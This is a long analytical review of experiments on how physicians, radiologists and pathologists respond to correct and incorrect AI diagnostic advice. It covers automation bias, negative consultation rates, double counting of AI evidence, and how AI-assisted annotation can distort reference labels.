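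These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the averages cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Nearly a third of the participants apparently never looked at the advice, so the effect on those who did look was presumably larger still.

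But this trial again compares wrong advice with right advice, without a group that received none. The 84.9% includes whatever help ChatGPT gave, and a physician with three good recommendations and three bad ones may have scored better or worse than she would have with none. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial also lacked an untrained group. Because every participant had taken the course, the results show that trained doctors can still be misled, but they don't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done or that the training was useless.

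Physicians did better in research described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, where their diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students, who had the knowledge but much less practice, deferred to the AI more. Dratsch and colleagues also found that experience helped, but their experienced participants still lost 37 points. The difference may be because an experienced doctor can test a written rationale against what she knows, but can't do this when the AI gives only a category. However, Qazi and colleagues also used written cases and their physicians were misled, so the type of advice can't be the whole explanation.

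It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, doctors are misled by wrong AI advice largely as they would be by wrong advice from any source. A hospital would still have reason to worry about wrong advice from an AI, because a single program may advise all of its doctors.

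### When doctors can see the outcomes

Doctors often learn what happened to their patients, so they might be expected to notice eventually if a program's answers don't match those outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using a task about treatment rather than diagnosis. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept those who said they were doctors and passed attention checks, which left 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

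The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, but the physicians could discover this only by tracking who recovered.

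In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for all patients, raising the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. A typical physician withheld the drug from 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, so six or seven fewer patients would be expected to recover.

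The physicians' own choices helped hide the mistake. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 65% compared with 48% in the other group. A physician who kept only a rough impression of who got better would have thought the label was correct. To notice the error, she had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at a rate of 70% in both groups.

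In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Recovery rates could no longer support the label, yet physicians gave the drug to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero for both groups.

These results are weaker evidence against the physicians than they seem. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, recovery rates often differ by about 14 percentage points by chance, so seeing 60 patients was not enough to rule out a reasonable belief that the label meant something. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are also both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that figure instead of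 subtracting the recoveries that would have happened without treatment.

The belief that a useless drug worked is harder to excuse, but it isn't clear that the AI caused it. People form such beliefs without AI when most patients recover on their own, and no group in the experiment saw patients without labels. Vinas and colleagues raise the possibility that the doctors' deference was reasonable. The disease was unknown, medical training encourages doctors to rely on established classifications, and nobody had told them whether this one had passed any tests.

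Physicians in the first experiment also rated how reliable they thought the AI was and answered questions about their attitudes to AI in general. Neither measure predicted how strongly the labels affected their prescribing. This fits anchoring better than trust as an explanation for the labels' influence, but self-reported trust is a crude measure, and a null result in a sample of about 100 is weak evidence for either explanation.

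### A voice assistant with its own errors

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure how often doctors reach an AI's wrong answer on their own. They did not plant any errors in the AI's advice.

Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, a language model instructed to play one of 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o listened and showed the doctor likely diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it also listened and produced diagnoses, but the doctor couldn't see them. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, provided it free for the study and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

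The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The list included the correct one in 75% of consultations with visible advice and 65% without it. After adjustment for doctor and case, the difference was 12.3 percentage points. The first diagnosis on the list was correct in 56.4% of consultations with visible advice and 50.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

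In the 51 consultations where doctors saw a wrong suggestion from the assistant, their first diagnosis matched it 29 times (57%). In the 47 where the wrong suggestion was hidden, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 19 times (40%). Most of the agreement therefore came from doctors and the assistant making the same mistakes independently, not from over-reliance. After adjustment, seeing the wrong advice raised agreement by 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

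Part of the shared error comes from the set-up. The assistant's only input was what was said, and the doctor chose the questions. If she asked only about the heart, both were likely to diagnose a heart problem.

The study's counts can be used to compare the effects of correct and incorrect advice, which its authors did not do. If the assistant was right in all the remaining consultations, doctors agreed with its correct suggestion in 73 of 89 (82%) when they could see it and 47 of 73 (64%) when they couldn't. Seeing the advice therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 17 when it was wrong. These numbers are raw and rather small, but they give little sign that doctors could tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Doctors did better overall with the assistant because it was right more often than wrong.

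Assistance seemed to raise accuracy by 44 points in the hardest cases and lower it by 8 points in the easiest. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat this as exploratory, because they classed a case as easy if unassisted doctors had solved it in the same experiment. Some cases will have been classed as easy because a few of those doctors got lucky, and assisted doctors would then appear to do worse on them even if the assistant had no effect.

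The hidden suggestions also show how planted errors differ from a program's own mistakes. Researchers can put a wrong label on a case that nearly every doctor would get right. A program's own mistakes may fall more often on cases that also mislead doctors, leaving fewer correct judgements for the wrong advice to change. These mistakes may also be harder to recognize, because the doctor sees the same misleading signs that produced the program's answer.

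### From the experiment to the clinic

The mammography and respiratory-failure experiments didn't have to resemble a clinic to refute the claim that a diagnostic program is safe because a qualified doctor will catch its mistakes. Qualified people missed many of the mistakes they were shown, even when a heat map pointed to the problem. The mammography experiment can't establish how many patients are harmed this way. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than programs in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for anyone.

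With 30% of suggestions wrong, inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues read about 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly. If they had responded in the same way to a program that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have read about 77% correctly. But they might have trusted that program more, because doctors who see wrong suggestions every few weeks have less reason to be suspicious than doctors who see them every few images. In practice, doctors may therefore receive bad advice less often than in these experiments but accept it more readily.

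A second difficulty is that the radiologists had good reason to trust the system after it gave ten correct suggestions in a row. By a simple textbook rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, they should have expected it to be right about 92% of the time. It was then right only 70% of the time. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, a radiologist who kept following it may have made a reasonable choice based on misleading information. The build-up of trust is fairly realistic, since hospitals have usually seen a program perform well before they buy it. A sudden drop in accuracy is less typical, although a faulty update or a new scanner might cause one.

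Nobody knows whether the lower stakes of an experiment make doctors more or less likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist reading for a study may skip a second look because no patient is waiting, or may be more careful than usual because researchers are watching. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. If so, doctors with real patients should resist bad advice better than volunteers do. In one trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, an analysis could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who hadn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how those doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

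These experiments don't provide enough information to estimate how many patients are injured. In the screening example from the first section, a program examining 10,000 women misses 5 of 50 cancers. If a radiologist working alone would have found 3 of those 5, and the program's all-clear changes her mind half the time, one or two women in 10,000 have a cancer missed that she would have caught. If it changes her mind a tenth of the time, the figure is about one in 33,000. Those missed cancers have to be weighed against the ones that the program found and she would have missed. Experiments with planted errors can help estimate how often she changes her mind, provided there is a record of her unaided reading. The other quantities have to be estimated from a real program's mistakes.

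## How often real AI errors overturn correct judgements

Researchers can count how many of the mistakes a real AI program makes are adopted by doctors. Usually, the same clinicians judge the same cases twice, first alone and then, some weeks later, with the program's output. Each case has a reference answer, so the researchers can tell whether a clinician's changed judgement went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and whether the program's advice was correct.

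People also change their minds on a second look without AI, so researchers need a control group that reads each case twice without AI to know how many changes the AI caused. Most of these studies have no such group.

### Tumour cells and the 25% mark

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA. Direct sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

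The participants judged 20 image patches alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each one. In both rounds, half of the patches came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers had trained the AI only on breast tissue, but the patches came from both breast and bowel tumours. The AI was very accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

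On average, the AI brought estimates closer to the reference value. The gap fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when there was one.

Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations by treating an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% mark as the reference value. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the participant crossed the mark to the AI's side. This move was correct in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so negative consultations made up about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates. Following the AI therefore lost more correct answers than it gained on whether a sample was fit for sequencing, although the same advice made the estimates more accurate on average.

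Both results can be true because the mark doesn't measure how far an estimate is from the reference value. If that value is 30%, a pathologist who moves from 60% to 24% has cut her error from 30 points to 6 but ended up on the wrong side of the mark. The final estimates in the 38 negative consultations, however, were off by 23.6 points on average, about twice the usual error. The count also leaves out harmful changes that don't cross the mark, such as a move from a correct 60% to 90%.

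Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent. There were 19 among the 280 estimates made with a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. Their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but chance could easily produce that gap with only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied so much. Rosbach and colleagues describe the gap without testing it. They have firmer evidence that participants moved further towards the AI when hurried, with the average normalized weight of advice rising from 0.48 to 0.54. A countdown on each image is also artificial, since pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many samples.

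In Rosbach and colleagues' regression, the participants' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. The researchers interpret this as moderate anchoring on the AI.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Suppose a pathologist ignored the AI in the second round and estimated again. The chance errors in her first estimate would not repeat, so if that estimate was bad, her second would on average be closer to the truth, and therefore often closer to the AI's figure too. If her errors were completely random and as large as the AI's, the regression would still give her first estimate and the AI's about half the weight each. A pathologist probably misjudges the same patch in a similar way each time, which makes the distortion smaller, but measuring how much smaller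 would require a second unaided round.

The weight of the AI's advice was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants seem to have recognized some of the bad advice, but the same problem affects this comparison, because a fresh look without AI would also have moved many of the worst first estimates towards the truth.

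More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale, from under 5 years of practice to over 15, so the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. However, only two participants had under 5 years of practice. Participants who had been confident in their unaided estimate also relied on the AI slightly less. But those who were more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more, by 0.08 for each extra point on a five-point scale. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI rely on it more. It could equally be that people who have moved to the AI's figure feel surer because they now agree with it.

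### Changes that the AI did not cause

An experiment with photographs of eardrums shows how much of the apparent harm from AI can be ordinary inconsistency between a clinician's own readings. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 clinicians, from junior residents to professors of otology. They diagnosed 100 images, then did so again three months later with a program that was right on 95 of them. In the second round they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones, or 3.5% of the 1,300 readings.

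In 33 of those 46 cases, the program had displayed the clinician's original, correct diagnosis, so she cannot have been following the AI when she abandoned it. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to variation in each clinician's own judgement over three months. That leaves at most 13 negative consultations, or 1% of readings.

The program was wrong on only five images, so the 1% doesn't show that clinicians were good at resisting bad advice. Judging from the study's counts, the clinician was right at first and the program wrong in between 41 and 46 readings. The clinician changed to a wrong answer in 13 of these, or about three in ten, compared with only about 4% of readings in which the program agreed with a right first answer. The AI's errors therefore seem to have drawn people away from correct diagnoses, although they don't explain all of the difference. The program's agreement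 may have kept some clinicians from abandoning a right answer, and the five images may have been harder for people too.

A negative consultation rate, the share of assisted decisions in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the program was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% reported in a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, and take this as a sign that automation bias is much the same across specialties. But the earlier studies mostly concerned yes-or-no decisions without images. More importantly, the rate can be 7% if the program is often wrong and doctors seldom follow its errors, or if it is seldom wrong and they nearly always do. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an estimate that erroneous decision support makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, a doctor who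 errs in 20% of cases unaided would err in about 25%.

Very small studies can make the effect look larger or more selective than it is. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees read the records of four children and decided whether to refer each for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, a program underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion. Participants made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Without the program they were right 66.7% of the time, more often than with correct advice.

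Only ten decisions involved wrong advice, and two more right answers among them would have nearly closed the gap. Each participant also saw different children with and without the program, so the study can't show that anyone abandoned a correct judgement. When the advice was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right and fully trained clinicians got four of their six, but these are small numbers. One case is still informative because the researchers had failed to delete a sentence stating that the child had autism, and the program suggested that he did not. Only two of the six participants who saw that suggestion decided correctly. Three of the six who read the record without the program did, so some people evidently missed or disregarded the sentence even without the program's advice.

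### Clinging to the first answer

The negative consultation rate doesn't count cases in which a doctor keeps a wrong first answer after seeing correct advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, counted both kinds of error among more than 300 medical professionals in six settings: knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. The paper calls these studies simulations. The practitioners and cases were real, but in most of these settings the researchers simulated the AI, setting its advice to be right about 80% of the time. Its errors were therefore closer to planted errors than to those of a working program.

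Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and immediately gave a final diagnosis. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

Cabitza and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing how often participants abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The pooled figure in their results table is −1.50 on a logarithmic scale, which means that participants abandoned the right answer only about 0.22 times as often as they kept it. The corresponding figure for keeping a wrong first answer after correct advice, which the researchers call self-anchoring bias, was 0.70, so participants kept the wrong answer about twice as often as they changed it. (The paper's text gives slightly different pooled figures, −1.83 and 0.56, which show the same pattern.) These doctors accepted about a third of the correct advice that contradicted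 them and a little under a fifth of the wrong advice. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they mostly kept their first answers.

Results differed between settings. Radiologists reading knee scans changed their answer in only 13% of disagreements with the AI. Orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures changed theirs in 44%, and they accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points in the spinal study and by 1 in the knee study. The paper reports a pooled gain across all six studies of 3.5 percentage points in its results section but 2 in its abstract.

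Cabitza and colleagues conclude that ignoring good advice is a bigger problem than following bad advice, and Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with 227 radiologists also found that they gave AI too little weight. The procedure in Cabitza's study probably contributed to its result. Someone who has just made a diagnosis may be reluctant to reverse it a moment later, whereas the pathologists made a fresh estimate after two weeks. Cabitza's headline measure, "appropriate reliance", was 28%, but it understates how well the doctors did. When doctor and AI were both right, the case counts only if the doctor's confidence then rose, so a doctor who was already certain and correct gets no credit.

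### Weighing corrected errors against new ones

AI helps doctors correct some errors and leads them into others, and the balance between the two varies widely. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists wrote conclusions for brain MRI reports with help from a language model. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents rated each breast on mammograms and revised their ratings four weeks later with a commercial program.

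| Study | Assisted readings | Changes for the better | Changes for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | 560 | 29 | 38 |
| Yi and colleagues, eardrums | 1,300 | 384 | 46 |
| *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, brain MRI | 500 | 104 | 24 |
| Cîrlig and colleagues, mammograms | 2,230 | 131 | 80 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The pathology row includes only changes that followed the AI across the 25% mark, while the mammography row counts movement towards or away from an expert rating. None of the studies had a control group that read twice without AI. The ratio also depends on how accurate the doctors were without AI. The clinicians in the eardrum study were right in 64% of their unaided readings, so a program with 95% accuracy could correct many errors. Doctors who were already right 95% of the time would make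 far fewer errors for AI to correct and many more correct judgements that it could overturn.

Experts can lose more correct judgements to AI errors than beginners, even if they are no more easily swayed, because they are more often right when they disagree with the AI. In the eardrum study, 5% of the professors' readings changed from right to wrong, compared with 2.2% of the senior residents'. In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, consultants were right in about 45% of their disagreements with the AI and junior residents in about 33%. A junior resident who always deferred to the AI would have gained about two correct answers for each one lost, while a consultant would have gained little.

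An AI program can greatly improve doctors' overall accuracy even when they follow most of its mistakes. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 American physicians looked for eight abnormalities in 750 images. With the program, whose maker employs several of the authors, sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. But the physicians' readings matched the program's output 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm.

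Not all of that agreement is over-reliance, because physicians without AI missed 46% of abnormalities and would have made many of the same misses anyway. Coincidence explains the false alarms less well, since unaided physicians raised one in only 19% of normal cases, though the program's false alarms may have involved images that also look abnormal to people. Morisset and colleagues describe the remaining cases, in which physicians overruled the program's mistakes, as evidence of synergy, but their figures fit a simpler account in which physicians mostly agreed with a program more accurate than they were.

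The net effect is the right measure for a hospital deciding whether to use such a program, provided that it weights errors by their consequences. With AI, some professors in the eardrum study diagnosed disease in ears they had first correctly judged free of it. The test images included no completely healthy ears. This kind of error would have far more opportunities to occur in a general practice, where many ears are healthy, so the favourable ratio of 384 to 46 might not hold there.

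A good net result also doesn't make the new errors acceptable if the hospital could avoid them, because the patients who are harmed are not the ones who benefit. In each negative consultation the doctor had already reached the right answer, so a better way of presenting the AI's output might preserve that answer without losing the improvements in other cases.

Counting changed diagnoses also misses changes in confidence. In 325 of the mammogram readings, residents changed only their confidence, and for 271 of these they said it was because they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. Overall, confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Because there was no second reading without AI, it is impossible to tell how much of the added confidence came from the program. But a resident who becomes surer of a wrong category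 is less likely to ask a colleague about it.

### When AI helps to write the answer key

All these counts rely on a reference answer, and a different one can change which advice counts as wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without an AI program that was right on 70% of them. The study used students rather than doctors because it concerned annotation, the labelling of images to train and test AI, which developers sometimes give to non-experts with AI assistance. It avoided some common design problems by randomising which session came first and, in the AI session, recording students' answers both before and after they saw the program's output.

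AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. After seeing the program's output, students corrected 184 wrong answers and changed 59 right answers to wrong ones. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the same X-rays without seeing the original labels, the program's output or the students' answers. They judged 23 of the 50 X-rays to be indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance in the main analysis. Students corrected 61 wrong answers on these X-rays and changed 40 right answers to wrong ones.

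Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 doubtful knees. The program was trained on labels from the same collection, so it steered students towards the collection's labels for those knees. Measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% of AI-assisted answers to 7.8%, partly because the doubtful images had been removed and partly because the new panel disagreed with the old labels on five of the remaining images. On three of those five, the program had found arthritis where the old label recorded none, and students who agreed with the program were now counted as correct instead of over-reliant. On the other two, the program and the old label had both classed the knee as healthy, and students who agreed were now counted as over-reliant. The panel's labels aren't necessarily more accurate, since its three members often gave different grades before they discussed the cases.

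In this experiment, the people who set the reference standard worked without AI. If they had seen the program's answers, they could have copied its errors into the standard. Suppose a program is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and experts who would label every image correctly alone adopt its answer on 30 of those 100, roughly the rate at which clinicians in the eardrum study abandoned right answers. The program's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, although it has not improved. A doctor who gives the true diagnosis on one of the 30 images is marked wrong, while one who abandons it for the program's answer is credited with correcting a mistake, so a negative consultation is counted as a benefit. If developers train the next program on these labels, it will learn the 30 errors as correct answers.

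This risk follows from the other experiments' findings on people who judge images with AI output on the screen. Baltay and colleagues did not test for it, and they found no sign that their program and the original labels shared a tendency to miss disease. Experts can avoid the risk by labelling images before they see any AI output, or by using a biopsy or the later course of the disease where available. Both take more time and money, which developers hope to save by using AI-assisted annotation.

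## The radiology experiment in which doctors gave AI too little weight

Counting changed diagnoses shows how often doctors follow wrong advice, but not whether they moved further towards it than the evidence justified. To measure this, Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment comparing what radiologists believed after seeing an AI prediction with what they should have believed according to Bayes' rule. They concluded that radiologists give AI too little weight, which at first seems to conflict with the experiments in which doctors followed planted errors.

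### How the experiment worked

The 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. Most of them worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: airspace opacity, meaning cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

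The AI, a Stanford program called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and displayed a probability for each finding, based only on the image. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the program's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, which gave them a fair basis for deciding how much to trust it.

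The experiment used three designs because each has its own weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 with each of the four combinations of information. No radiologist saw the same patient twice, so memory could not affect the readings, but this design doesn't show how the AI's prediction changes one radiologist's view of one patient. In the second, the 33 VinMec radiologists read the same 60 cases with all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In the third, another 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it.

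Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the judgments of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai as the reference standard. The specialists read all 324 cases with the clinical history but without AI, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those five specialists.

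### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients who had a finding above patients who did not. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. Since the AI outperformed most of the radiologists, this shift should have improved their accuracy.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. With the X-ray alone, their probability estimates were off by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The AI's predictions raised that error by 0.3 points, though the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about half a point to an increase of about one point. Clinical history, which the program lacked, reduced the error by 4%, so the radiologists could make use of extra information.

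Average accuracy stayed flat because two opposite effects cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when it put the probability between about 20% and 60%.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This result is less secure, because the researchers sorted cases by the same unaided readings they used to measure the effect. A radiologist who happens to put the probability of a finding at 2% in one reading will tend to give a higher figure in the next, with or without AI. If the patient is healthy, that increase looks like harm from the AI. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

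How puzzling the result is depends on whose readings count as correct. If the standard is the other participants' readings with clinical history, rather than those of the five specialists, the AI beats only 43% of the radiologists, and there is less reason to expect it to help. Across the alternative standards that the researchers tried, the average effect of AI ranged from reducing error by 0.6 points to increasing it by 1.9 points. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used yes-or-no answers on 15 findings instead of probabilities on two, and calculated that AI raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. The average effect is close to zero on all these measures, but it is positive on some and negative on others.

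### Two errors that partly cancel

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two weights in the updating formula using data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. In the best-fitting version, the weight on the AI's evidence (b) was 0.26 and the weight on the doctor's own estimate (d) was 0.88. Radiologists in this version show both automation neglect and double counting.

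With these weights, the doctor in the earlier example moves from 20% to 32% when the program flags the case. If the program has found something she overlooked, the right answer is 59%, so her estimate is much too low. Her estimate is slightly too high if the program has reacted to the shadow she had already noticed, because the right answer is then 27%.

Under-weighting alone can't explain why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm. If d equals 1, under-weighting never leads a doctor to change a decision that Bayes' rule would have left alone. If d is 0.88, a doctor's own estimate drifts slightly towards 50%, from 20% to 23% for example, which could lead to the wrong decision in a few close cases. But d was 1.07 when the researchers included all the findings that had AI predictions, so this drift probably didn't cause the harm.

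Double counting does explain it. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, that a radiologist puts its probability at 30% for one patient, and that the AI also predicts 30%. If both figures are based on the same shadow in the image, the AI's prediction adds nothing and she should stay at 30%. But because 30% is twice the base rate, she treats the prediction as new evidence of disease, and under the estimated weights she moves to 37%. The radiologists' recommendations implied that the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold for follow-up at about 33%. At 37% she therefore recommends follow-up, whereas at 30% she would correctly have decided against it. In the experiment, radiologists likewise raised their probabilities on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have lowered them.

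As a further test, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence.

| The AI's evidence, if treated as separate | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
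| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

A doctor who followed Bayes' rule would have gained in every row, but the radiologists gained only in the first. Weighted by their shares, the three observed changes add up to an increase of about 0.2 points, close to the flat average. The fitted model predicts the directions of the changes correctly but not their sizes. In the first row, it predicts a gain of only 1.8 points, while the radiologists gained 9.5. The sorting also relies on unaided readings, and chance variation in those may have enlarged the differences.

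Double counting is the better established of the two errors. The estimate of b was similar when Agarwal and colleagues used a different machine-learning method in the November 2025 version of the paper, which gave 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d. But it depends on treating radiologists' slider answers as literal probabilities. Some radiologists say 60% when the true frequency is 30%, and when the researchers corrected the unaided estimates for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. With the weights almost equal, there is little sign that radiologists favoured their own evidence over the AI's. The model with double counting still fitted better than its rivals.

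### When to show the doctor the prediction

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assigned each case based on the AI's prediction and how accurate each option had been in the experiment, so the result doesn't depend on the updating formula. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 per patient, treated the AI as free, and varied the cost of a missed finding.

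For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100, because the errors a radiologist would prevent cost less than her time. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, with the AI deciding the rest alone. Radiologists should not see the AI's prediction in most of the cases they decide, and should use it in at most about a quarter of all cases. Compared with a radiologist reading every case unaided, the most accurate of these policies makes less costly errors and saves $4.90 of her time per patient.

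Few cases are best handled by a radiologist with AI assistance. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than it was, and seeing its prediction made them less accurate. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

This result assumes that radiologists keep combining evidence as they did in the experiment. A radiologist who updated correctly could only gain from seeing the AI's prediction, so it would make sense to show it to her for every case she is given. If a miss were very costly, most cases would then go to radiologists who see the prediction. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because in those cases the radiologist would end up agreeing with it. Training that stopped radiologists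 from double counting would therefore remove the reason for hiding the AI's predictions, but part of the argument for automation would remain. The experiment did not test such training.

The calculation also treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who must still check the same X-ray for a broken rib saves little time when the AI decides whether there is an opacity. The AI's large share of cases depends on the specialists' standard, by which it outperformed most of the radiologists.

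The best division of work also changes with the cost of a radiologist's time, which is higher on a busy night. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that learns from past cases how people respond to different presentations of the AI's output. A hospital could enter new costs and get a new rule for when to consult a doctor and what to show her, without retraining the system. In three tests, one of which used recorded decisions by radiologists working with AI, the method's policies did about as well as the alternatives or better.

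### Who benefits from the AI

A hospital that wanted to give AI only to the doctors it helps would have trouble identifying them in advance. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists across 15 findings. Years of practice, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

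Radiologists' unaided skill did not predict how much they benefited from AI either, although it seemed to at first. A radiologist who happens to read badly on the day she works without AI will look both unskilled and greatly helped by it. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

In the mammography experiment, by contrast, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners. The two results are compatible, because the mammography experiment measured resistance to wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all advice. Wrong advice may harm experienced radiologists' accuracy less and correct advice may also help it less, which would leave no difference overall. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

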